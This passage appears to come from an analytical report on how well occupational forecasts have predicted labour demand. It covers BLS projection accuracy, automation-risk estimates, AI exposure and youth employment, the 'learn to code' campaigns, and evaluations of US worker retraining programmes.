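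The ratios between occupations and qualifications were another weak point. In an earlier review for the OECD, Robinson Hollister compared the reasons a country's educational needs might change. The most important seemed to be changes in the schooling of people within the same occupation. The work may have become harder, or employers may have hired more educated people because more were available. In the second case, the supply of graduates was creating the "requirement" that planners thought they were measuring.

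*An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient "Manpower Requirements" Model, 1960-1970* (Freeman, 1979) gave the method an easier test. It used the actual 1970 employment of each American industry and kept the mix of occupations within industries at its 1960 level, so errors could come only from changes in that mix. Across 254 occupations, the method explained much of the change in employment but left sizeable errors. Freeman also found that employers hired fewer people in occupations that became more expensive. The fixed ratios worked as well as they did because relative wages had moved much less than employment. Forecasts that compared demand with supply did worse, and some predicted shortages where surpluses followed, largely because forecasters had projected supply badly.

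The oil crisis of the early 1970s then made French and West German forecasts inaccurate. The French government left comparisons of supply and demand by occupation out of its plan for 1976–80. Hughes writes that forecasters in several countries lowered their ambitions and offered their numbers as background for career advice and training policy instead of as quotas for colleges.

### Official projections in the United States

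The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had developed the manpower requirements method in the 1950s, and it used its projections mainly for career guidance from the start. Its record is therefore unusually long. Hughes (1993), in *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries*, gives the errors in two early sets. (The average ignores whether a projection was too high or too low.)

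| Period | Occupations compared | Average error | Range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 9 broad groups | 6% | −7% to +10% |
| 1960–75 | 76 detailed occupations | 21% | −43% to +136% |
| 1970–80 | 9 broad groups | 7% | −17% to +1% |
| 1970–80 | 64 detailed occupations | 22% | −47% to +89% |

Forecasts for broad groups of occupations are more accurate because errors cancel out. If the bureau expects too many machinists and too few welders, its total for skilled manual workers may still be about right. But people train as machinists or welders, so a training agency needs the forecasts for individual occupations, which are less accurate. The bureau projected 162 occupations for 1960–75, but the census changed its definitions so much that evaluators could check only 76.

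Rosenthal (1999), the official then in charge of the BLS projections, found in *The quality of BLS projections* that they had captured broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over time. Stekler and Thomas (2005) found in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* that the projections made in 1989 were mostly about as accurate as simple extrapolation.

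The most recent check is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers 2014 to 2024. In 86% of cases, the bureau correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. That is only slightly better than projecting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew.

The bureau also compares its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share of employment. For detailed occupations, the gaps between projected and actual shares add up to 19.6 percentage points for the bureau and 21.1 for the naive forecast. These sums count each misplaced job twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so the bureau put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation and the naive forecast about 10.6%. The bureau's research into industries and technologies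 therefore reduced the share of misplaced jobs by less than one percentage point.

The average gain was small, but results varied by occupation. The bureau did far better than the naive forecast for factory production workers and for health professionals such as nurses, and clearly better for office workers. It did worse for health care support, which includes nursing aides, and for transport, both common fields for public retraining in the United States. It also did slightly worse for occupations that require a certificate but no degree, taken as a group. Changes in how the government classifies jobs may explain some of these results.

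The size of changes is harder to project than their direction. Employment grew by 12.9% over the decade, about twice the 6.5% that the bureau expected. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the mix of jobs has changed two or three times as much as projected. In his most extreme case, the bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. Retail sales employment declined when the bureau had expected it to hold steady. Cautious forecasts tend to miss such extremes, which is a serious drawback for training policy because policymakers most need to know which occupations are about to boom or collapse.

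Turning points in the economy are even harder to forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not try to predict recessions, because it assumes full employment in its target year. *BLS total employment projections usually close* reports that the bureau's projection of 19% employment growth for 1980–90 was almost exactly right, but that it projected 15% for 1984–95, when employment actually grew by 22%. The *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) reports that the severity of the 2007–2009 recession complicated the record for 2008 and 2010, and notes errors in mining, construction and manufacturing. An unforeseen recession can make a sensible choice of course turn out badly, as seems to have happened at first for the Ohio students who lost their jobs in 2006 or 2007.

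### The 47% estimate

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, which became the best-known forecast of automation. They asked which jobs machines would be able to do, rather than extrapolating employment trends.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) started with 702 occupations in a US government database that describes what each job involves. With a group of machine learning experts, Frey and Osborne picked 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not. They then chose nine scores from the database for things that were difficult for machines, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others.

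A statistical classifier learned how the nine scores differed between the occupations labelled 1 and those labelled 0. It then used that pattern to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high risk. Those occupations accounted for 47% of American employment.

The 98% figure for bookkeeping clerks means that their nine scores closely resembled those of occupations the experts had labelled automatable, not that a bookkeeper had a 98% chance of losing her job by some date. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", but did not estimate how many would be. They checked that the classifier could predict labels it had not seen, but this tested only whether the experts' judgements were consistent, not whether they were correct.

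The main criticism of these forecasts was that they judged whole occupations, although machines usually take over individual tasks. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half her time with clients. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. They noted that only about a quarter of bookkeeping clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact, and they put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. A later approach, described by the OECD, gave 10% for the United States and an average of 14% across countries.

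These lower figures are more believable, but they aren't independent evidence about what machines can do, because both are still based on Frey and Osborne's original judgements. The 70% threshold also exaggerates the disagreement. If a closer look at people's tasks lowers a job's score from 75% to 65%, the job drops out of the high-risk count.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. They appear to have used the OECD's later risk scores instead of Frey and Osborne's, so their study tests the general approach more than the 47% estimate. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth overall.

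The ranking had some predictive value, but a high-risk occupation was more likely to grow slowly than to disappear. Even the slower growth might have had other causes, such as trade or older computer systems.

Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied occupations that writers on automation often use as examples. Conversable Economist's *Technology and job categories in decline* (2022) reports that he used employment figures from 1999 until just before the pandemic, along with projections to 2029, and found little sign that job losses in these occupations had accelerated since the recent advances in AI and robotics began. However, his data predate generative AI.

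Some high-risk work clearly makes up a smaller share of American employment than it did. Between 2014 and 2024, the share fell by about two percentage points for office and administrative jobs, a large part of Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, and by about 1.7 points for sales jobs, judging by the errors of the bureau's naive forecast. But total employment grew, and millions of people still work in both fields. A training agency that had taken the 47% estimate literally in 2013 would have closed courses for many occupations in which employers kept hiring.

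Similarly, an earlier forecast identified about a quarter of American jobs as ones that could move abroad, but Anthropic notes that most of them still had healthy employment growth a decade later. In both cases the forecasters considered what was technically possible, but what employers do also depends on cost, law, customers and how much more people buy when the price falls.

### Routine work and AI exposure

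Generative AI has also changed the ranking of jobs at risk. Older measures score an occupation by how routine it is, based for example on how often the worker repeats a task or whether a machine sets the pace. Clerks and assembly workers score high, and most professionals score low. Measures of AI exposure also rank clerks near the top, but they put many professionals there too, and most manual workers near the bottom.

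Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory proposed one such measure in a 2026 study for Anthropic. They start with the usual question of whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes, then count the task only if enough people use Claude, the company's AI model, for it at work. A task that Claude does automatically gets full weight, and one where it assists a person gets half. A job's "observed exposure" is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%.

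The table sets their scores beside Frey and Osborne's.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | Observed AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% | 67% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | 0% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 75% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order of the occupations is comparable. A zero means the tasks appeared too rarely in the data to count. Data entry is near the top on both measures, but the rankings differ for the other occupations. A kitchen worker who retrained as a programmer would have lowered their risk on one measure and raised it on the other.

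The same conflict affects evaluations of retraining. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* uses an index that gives half its weight to changes in pay and half to changes in how routine a person's work is. The paper acknowledges that someone who moves into less routine work can count as a success while becoming more exposed to AI. It keeps the older measure because its records mostly predate generative AI, and because exposure does not show whether AI will replace workers or help them. That choice is reasonable for judging how well the programme protected people from earlier technology, but it is little help in deciding which courses to fund now.

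Avoiding both risks is possible but can mean lower pay. A bookkeeper who became a lifeguard would be much less exposed to AI, but she would probably earn less. Massenkoff and McCrory found that just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure. A government that steered people towards the least exposed jobs would therefore put many of them in badly paid work.

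### Does AI exposure predict job losses?

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their scores for observed exposure to AI with the government's projections of job growth for 2024 to 2034. For every ten points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. An occupation with 75% exposure, the score for programmers, would therefore be projected to grow 4.5 percentage points less over the decade than one with none. The standard measure, which is based only on what AI could do in theory, showed no such relationship.

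These two forecasts agree, but one of them has barely beaten extrapolation in the past. Actual employment is a better test. Massenkoff and McCrory used a large government survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could miss a small effect but would detect a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%.

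The researchers did find a possible effect on people aged 22 to 25, who were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in a highly exposed occupation, but the result was only just statistically significant. Some of them may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

Payroll records give a stronger signal for the same age group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread, economy-wide job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. This gap is relative, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would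 mean that employment in the exposed occupations had fallen from 100 to about 89. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that results like these can depend on the measure of AI used, and that exposed occupations differ from others in ways besides exposure. For instance, employers in some of them hired too many people during the pandemic and might have hired less afterward anyway. That explanation has become less convincing, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Exposure therefore seems somewhat useful for predicting where young people will find it harder to get a first job.

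Exposure scores have so far been much less useful for predicting which experienced workers will lose their jobs. This could change quickly, since the theoretical part of Massenkoff and McCrory's measure reflects what language models could do in early 2023, and today's models can do far more. For now, an agency that used exposure scores to pick people for retraining would choose many experienced, well-paid office workers who are no more likely than anyone else to lose their jobs.

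## Computer programming as the recommended skill

In the 2010s, governments, charities and technology companies told young people to learn to code, a skill that AI later became good at. The advice is a useful test of training policy because it named one skill, was based on official forecasts and matched real demand.

### The campaigns and their forecasts

Code.org, an American nonprofit founded in 2013, ran the best-known campaign. That December it launched the Hour of Code, an introductory lesson that schools around the world adopted. The campaign's most quoted statistic was that the United States would have 1.4 million computing jobs by 2020 but only 400,000 computer science students to fill them.

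Governments made similar arguments. When the European Commission started its Grand Coalition for Digital Jobs in 2013, it forecast up to 900,000 unfilled IT jobs by 2015. In September 2014, England made programming part of the compulsory curriculum from the age of five, replacing a subject that had mostly taught office software. In the United States, President Obama's TechHire programme of 2015 paid for short IT courses for adults. A year later, he asked Congress for $4 billion for schools under his Computer Science for All plan, but Congress never approved the money.

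The 1.4 million figure came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2010–20 and included openings left by people who retired or changed occupation. Comparing it with the number of computer science students made sense only if nobody else could do the work. But *Guestworkers in the High-Skill U.S. Labor Market* (Salzman, Kuehn and Lowell, 2013) found that only 24% of American IT workers had a four-year degree in computer science or mathematics, and 36% had no degree at all. The planners of the 1960s had also exaggerated how closely occupations depend on particular qualifications.

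The bureau correctly predicted that demand would grow, but not which jobs would benefit. It expected the number of software developers, who design programs as well as write them, to grow by 30% between 2010 and 2020, and it did rise sharply. The bureau also expected 12% more "computer programmers", its name for people who mainly turn other people's designs into code, but their number fell from about 363,000 to 186,000. Although employers relabelled some of these jobs, work that consisted only of writing code seems to have been shrinking well before generative AI.

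Students responded strongly to the boom. American universities awarded about 40,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2009–10 and more than 100,000 in 2020–21. The campaigns did not cause all of this growth, since the number had already reached 51,000 by 2012–13 and those graduates had enrolled before Code.org existed. High salaries and the spread of smartphones probably attracted more students than the campaigns did.

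### What the first cohorts earned

People who studied computing in these years generally did well. In a 2019 New York Times article, the economist David Deming reported that full-time workers aged 23 to 25 with degrees in computer science or engineering earned an average of $61,744 in 2017, 37% more than the $45,032 average for those who had studied history or social science.

Some of that gap is selection bias, since students who choose computing tend to be better at mathematics. *Computer Science for All?* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024) deals with part of this problem by using the fact that Maryland high schools began offering computer science in different years. It estimates that taking a course made students ten percentage points more likely to choose computing as their main subject at college and raised their early-career earnings by about 8%. But these students entered the labour market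 while demand was strong, so the result may not hold for pupils taking the same course now.

There is less evidence on coding courses for adults. Per Scholas raised earnings substantially, but it mostly trained people for IT support. In Poland, Athey and Palikot (2022) held lotteries for two programmes that helped women move into technology. Mentoring by someone in the industry raised the share who found a technology job within four months from 29% to 42%. A cheaper programme, in which women built a portfolio of work, raised it from 20% to 29%. Both programmes helped women prove or market their skills more than they taught new ones, so the trials are weak evidence about learning to code from scratch.

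Commercial bootcamps, which promised to turn beginners into programmers within months, mostly advertised job placement rates with no comparison group. Some rates were also false. In 2024 the American consumer finance regulator penalised BloomTech, a large online bootcamp, for advertising that 71% to 86% of its students found jobs. The company's own records showed that the share was closer to 50%, and as low as 30% for one group of students.

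### Why the advantage shrinks with experience

Even before AI, the reward for a technical degree was largest at the start of a career. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, set out to explain why. They used a database of online job advertisements that recorded the skills each employer asked for, and compared advertisements from 2007 with those from 2019. For each occupation they calculated the share of advertisements that mentioned a skill in each year, then added up the changes for all skills, ignoring whether each was a rise or a fall:

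skill change = sum over all skills of |share in 2019 − share in 2007|

Suppose that the share of advertisements for web developers asking for Adobe Flash fell from 30% in 2007 to 2% in 2019, while the share asking for JavaScript rose from 40% to 55% and the share asking for Python rose from 5% to 25%. If demand for other skills did not change, the score would be 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.63. An occupation whose employers asked for the same skills in both years would score zero. Computing and engineering jobs changed much faster than jobs in teaching or health care.

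Deming and Noray then treat the reward for experience as a race between learning and obsolescence. People learn each year at work, but some of what they already know stops being useful. A programmer may learn as much as a teacher, but more of her knowledge goes out of date, while most of what the teacher learns stays useful. Each year the programmer also meets new graduates who have just studied the latest tools. Her pay therefore starts high and rises slowly.

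A simple calculation shows how quickly a large lead can disappear. If technical graduates start 37% ahead and their pay grows by 3% a year, while other graduates' pay grows by 5%, the lead lasts for

ln(1.37) ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.03) = 16 years

or until about the age of 40. The growth rates are invented, but the result is close to what Deming reported for men. At 40, those with degrees in computer science or engineering earned an average of $124,458, and those who had studied history or social science earned $131,154. In an earlier version of the paper with Noray, the premium for applied technical degrees fell by more than half in the first decade after college.

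The technical graduates' pay had doubled, and other graduates caught up partly by moving into management and law, often after further study. Many technical graduates also left for jobs whose skills changed more slowly, and the most able tended to leave sooner. A forecast of demand for programmers would not have included these moves, though by age 40 the main financial benefit of a degree that paid well at 24 may be that it led to a different job.

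### AI and the first job

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI systems' scores on software engineering tests rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had already fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, according to the first version of the same payroll study, published in August 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported 6.1% unemployment among recent computer science graduates in 2023, compared with 3.2% among philosophy graduates. The computer science graduates who found work still earned a median of $80,000, one of the highest figures for any subject, and relatively few were in jobs that didn't need a degree.

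The latest version, from August 2026, covers all occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. These changes produce the 19% gap between the two groups. The most exposed occupations employed 57% of the age group's workers at the start, so their decline alone would have cut its total employment by about 6%. Growth in the other occupations offset most of that, and the total fell by only 1.9%.

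Employers mostly stopped hiring young people rather than dismissing them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both groups of occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed group. A retraining programme only for people who have been made redundant would therefore miss most of those affected, because they were never hired.

The records come from firms that used one payroll company, ADP, throughout the period. They overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations and omit firms that opened or closed. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction, so 19% is probably too high for the whole country.

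### Interest rates, overhiring and other causes

The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because much else changed for office workers after 2022. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, which hurts software companies that spend now in the hope of profits years later. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that such conditions explain the pattern better than AI does. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but vacancies in exposed occupations had started to fall months before ChatGPT appeared, which makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI.

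Remote work may also be contributing to youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment*, reports research finding that working from home weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. Beginners learn a lot from experienced colleagues, which is harder if nobody is in the office.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus the change in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

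| What the comparison allows for | Ages 22–25 | 95% range | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 | +3.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 | +2.5 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 | +2.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 | +0.8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Education matters much more. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, which is then not clearly different from zero. One possible explanation is that something unrelated to AI has reduced demand for young graduates in general. Another is that adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, because AI is good at what people learn from books and courses and so should most affect occupations that employ many graduates. Brynjolfsson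 and colleagues also found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

Overhiring is the most plausible rival explanation for programmers in particular. Software vacancies on the job site Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell well below their starting level. Canada had a similar boom. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, notes that the share of Canadians in their twenties with well-paid, highly exposed jobs has slipped since 2022, after a sharp rise.

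If the decline were just a correction, it should have stopped once employment was back to normal. Across exposed occupations in the payroll data, the position of young workers had returned roughly to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, but it kept falling. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing occupations. That makes AI a more likely cause of the general pattern, but it can't show how much of the decline among programmers came from AI rather than the end of a hiring boom.

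Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and held up or grew where they mainly use it as an assistant. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

### France and Canada

French data show a similar drop in hiring but no clear drop in employment. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) puts the fall since November 2022 among people aged 21 to 29 at 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. This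 gap of 20.8 percentage points shrinks with age.

The French figure counts people who start a permanent job, while the American 19% counts people who have a job, so the two measure different things even though they are almost identical. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young people, and each year 20 leave and 20 join. If hiring falls by 28%, only about 14 join. But if people also become less willing to leave, and only 14 do, the firms still employ 100. Something like this may be happening in France, because Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations had also fallen. Total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

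The Canadian evidence gives less support to the AI explanation. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a study for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Some of the patterns had begun before ChatGPT, and the study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, a newer Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for that decline. Hiring of young people had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI.

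Young Canadians are having trouble finding work. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to layoffs. When firms of every kind stop hiring, new entrants suffer first, even if no machine can do their work. A general hiring slump could look like an effect of AI in a country where many young people start out in jobs exposed to AI. Such a slump would not explain why hiring fell almost four times as much in France's most exposed occupations as in its least exposed.

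### Experienced programmers and entrants

Experienced programmers have so far done much better than beginners. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that in exposed occupations where young people lost ground, employment of older workers stayed fairly stable or kept growing. In Canada, employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding grew overall between 2022 and 2025, but mainly among people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated, according to a study by Mehdi and Frenette as summarized by Redim, a website for people who want to move to Canada.

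Since 2022, newcomers have been the ones in difficulty, which is nearly the opposite of what Deming and Noray's model would predict. In their account, new graduates have the advantage when technology changes quickly, because they bring the latest skills while older workers' knowledge goes out of date. This happened to German machinists, who lost out to newly trained apprentices when computer-controlled machines arrived.

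Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught, more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. Junior programmers often get small, well-defined tasks, such as writing a function to someone else's specification, and AI can do many of these. Senior programmers decide what to build and notice when code that passes its tests will cause trouble later. If AI does the easier tasks, this judgement may become more valuable, much as it did for bookkeepers who kept the difficult parts of their work.

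Experienced programmers' advantage may not last. AI systems are taking on longer and less clearly defined projects, and these programmers have benefited partly from already having jobs when hiring slowed. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get another job. An experienced programmer who is made redundant may therefore be in a much weaker position than one would expect from the employment figures for her age group.

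### Advice based on earlier graduates

Someone who took up the advice early and graduated in 2014 is now about 34. She had eight years of strong demand before ChatGPT, and she was already experienced by the time AI could do a beginner's work. In the payroll data, employment of 31- to 34-year-olds grew about as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Someone who enrolled in 2021 because of that graduate's salary finished in 2025, when there were far more computing graduates and fewer firms were hiring beginners. Although the two may have learned much the same things, the first graduate's earnings, which were good evidence that her own degree had paid off, were a poor guide to what the second would earn.

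Part of this problem is much older than AI. Students choose a subject based on current salaries, but they enter the labour market about four years later, along with many others who made the same choice. Richard Freeman showed in the 1970s that this delay could produce repeated surpluses and shortages of engineers. Computing has already been through one such cycle. American universities awarded about 59,000 computing degrees in 2003–04, mostly to students who had enrolled during the internet boom. After the crash, fewer students chose the subject, and the number fell to about 38,000 by 2008–09, just before demand began to rise rapidly again.

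Students are again turning away from computing. In a survey by the Computing Research Association in autumn 2025, 62% of computing departments reported that undergraduate enrolment had fallen. At the University of California, the number of computer science students fell by 6% that year and 3% the year before. If AI keeps taking over entry-level work, they are right to leave. But the students who avoided computing after the crash were also reacting sensibly to a bad job market, and many of them missed the best decade for programmers.

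## Retraining workers from jobs exposed to AI

A 45-year-old customer service worker may have to retrain because of AI. Two studies of the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main American retraining system, seem to conflict on how well it would help such a worker. Benjamin Hyman, who also wrote the favourable study of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and three colleagues find large and growing gains for trainees from exposed jobs. Julian Jacobs and Jordan Canedy find that the system rarely moves people into jobs that are harder to automate.

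### Trainees compared with other jobseekers

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024. Before 2020, workers from highly exposed jobs earned about $900 a quarter more after training than similar people who only got help finding a job. By 2022–2024 the gain had grown to $2,900, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations, according to the study. The spread of courses that teach skills useful alongside AI contributed less.

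Hyman and colleagues (August 2025 draft) built their comparison group by pairing each trainee with someone who left the system in the same year, came from the same broad group of occupations and had a similar level of AI exposure. They also looked for partners who lived nearby and were similar in age, sex, race and education. The most common exposed jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

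Before entering the system, trainees from exposed jobs had earned within about $80 a quarter of the workers they were matched with, even though the researchers did not match on past earnings. This is reassuring, but people with similar pay can still differ in motivation and prospects. The draft argues that having caseworkers decide who gets training adds an element of chance, but caseworkers may also choose the people they expect to do well.

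A gain of $2,900 a quarter is $11,600 a year, more than ten times the average in randomised trials of American training. Those trials include people who never attended, which lowers the average, but not by enough to explain the gap. Even Year Up, which has the strongest trial results of any sector programme, raised earnings by only $8,251 a year. Selection bias therefore probably explains part of the gain.

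The study also measures earnings only after people leave the system, so it omits the cost of lock-in. In the draft, trainees from exposed jobs stayed in the system for an average of 5.05 quarters, compared with 3.15 for their partners. They had previously earned $10,949 a quarter. If a trainee would otherwise have worked at that pay for the extra 1.9 quarters, she gave up about $20,800. At the draft's average gain of $1,466 a quarter, she would need

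$20,800 ÷ $1,466 = 14 quarters

to recover it, but the records follow her for only three. The true cost is probably lower, since many trainees would have spent some of that time out of work.

### What changed after the draft

The revised version adds a year of data and draws a different lesson from it.

| | August 2025 draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 1.6 million, 2012–2023 | 1.9 million, 2012–2024 |
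| Quarterly gain, highly exposed jobs | $1,470 on average | $900 before 2020, $2,900 in 2022–2024 |
| Quarterly gain, less exposed jobs | Higher, but mostly from recent years | High throughout |
| Main emphasis | Lower gains for people aiming at AI-intensive jobs | Gains from moving into less exposed jobs |

Trainees who aimed at AI-intensive jobs gained $1,039 a quarter, less than half the $2,272 gained by those who aimed at less exposed jobs. This difference does not measure the effect of choosing one target over the other, because people who aimed at AI-intensive jobs started with higher pay and so had less to make up. The draft reported that they gained 29% less, but that figure compares them with the $1,466 average for trainees from exposed jobs. The two groups overlap, and the people aiming at AI-intensive jobs seem to have come from every kind of occupation.

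The label "AI-intensive" is also misleading, because it covers any occupation whose tasks suit machine learning, including office clerk, whether or not the worker uses AI. The result is therefore a reason for caution about training people for exposed clerical jobs, but weak evidence about courses that teach people to work with AI.

The draft attributed the recent gains to a shortage of workers, suggesting that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. The revised results fit this explanation less well, because a shortage should also have helped people from less exposed jobs, whose gains had been high all along. Still, exposed workers gained the most when many employers were short of staff, and those gains may not last if many firms automate the same work at once.

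### The AI Retrainability Index

Hyman and colleagues also rank occupations by how well their former workers move into more exposed jobs. Their AI Retrainability Index combines two comparisons between each trainee and her partner. In simplified form,

score = (trainee's change in exposure − partner's change in exposure) × pay score

The pay score measures how much more the trainee's pay grew than her partner's, on a scale from 0 for the worst result in the data to 1 for the best. Suppose a paralegal's new job is 0.6 standard deviations more exposed than her old one, her partner's new job is 0.1 more exposed than the partner's old one, and her pay score is 0.8. Her result is (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.4.

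The index works badly for people who move to jobs less exposed to AI. If a customer service worker becomes a lorry driver and her exposure falls by 1.5 standard deviations more than her partner's, a pay score of 0.8 gives her an index score of −1.2, while a pay score of 0.4 gives her −0.6. She would therefore rank higher with the smaller pay gain, so a low index score does not mean that retraining failed.

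Legal occupations, mostly paralegals, ranked first of 23 broad groups in the draft, and only three groups scored above zero. Many paralegals moved into jobs that machines can probably also do, such as insurance claims clerk. Office and administrative workers ranked 22nd, since former customer service representatives often became lorry drivers or movers. Many nursing assistants raised their pay by becoming registered nurses, but they also ranked low because their exposure to AI hardly changed.

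The draft also counts an occupation as "AI-retrainable" if its trainees, on average, did at least as well as their partners in both pay and exposure. Between 26% and 39% of occupations qualified, depending on the measure of exposure. Among occupations that were highly exposed to begin with, only 21% to 23% qualified, partly because people who start near the top of the scale have little room to move up. The 26% to 39% range therefore overstates the prospects of the workers most likely to need help.

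### Everyone who used the system

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, the May 2026 paper by Jacobs and Canedy, covers more than 23 million records. Only about 4.5% of them involve training, because most participants get lighter help such as job matching and careers advice. The paper scores each person by changes in pay and in two kinds of routine task, cognitive and manual:

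index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine cognitive tasks − 0.25 × change in routine manual tasks

Each change lies on a scale from −1 to 1. If a woman's pay rises by 0.2, her routine cognitive tasks fall by 0.1 and her routine manual tasks stay the same, her index is 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. The median participant scored 0.01, almost no change. Among participants with complete enough records, 27% stayed in the same occupation and 45% in the same industry. Someone whose employer closed may do best in a similar job elsewhere, but few participants can have escaped automation by retraining.

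Among people who received training, 61% had a positive index, compared with 58% of those who did not. The advantage came from pay. Jacobs and Canedy also describe small improvements in task content, but their averages show that trainees' work became more routine. Scores rose by 0.02 for routine cognitive tasks and 0.06 for routine manual tasks. This fits the jobs trainees found, of which lorry driving was the most common at 16%, followed by registered nursing at 5%.

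These results make the system look better than it is, because the index leaves out anyone without earnings afterwards. Suppose 100 people each earned $8,000 a quarter before they entered. Afterwards, 70 find jobs at $8,800 a quarter and 30 find no work. Average pay among those with a job rises by 10%, but average earnings across all 100 fall by 23%, to $6,160. Hyman and colleagues also left out people with gaps in their earnings, but they did so for both trainees and partners, and including periods without earnings barely changed their results.

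Higher pay after a programme also does not show that the programme caused it. Before they entered, trainees had earned about half as much as other participants, often after a recent setback, so many would have recovered some of their pay anyway. When Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar people who did not train, the trainees' advantage disappeared, and their index was 0.009 lower, which is close to zero.

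The main index also needs records that list an occupation both before and after the programme, and only about 1% do. Judging by the paper's figures for each state, more than a third of these come from Mississippi and almost none from New York. The researchers reweighted the sample by characteristics such as age, race and income, but not by state, so the results could partly reflect Mississippi's labour market and record-keeping.

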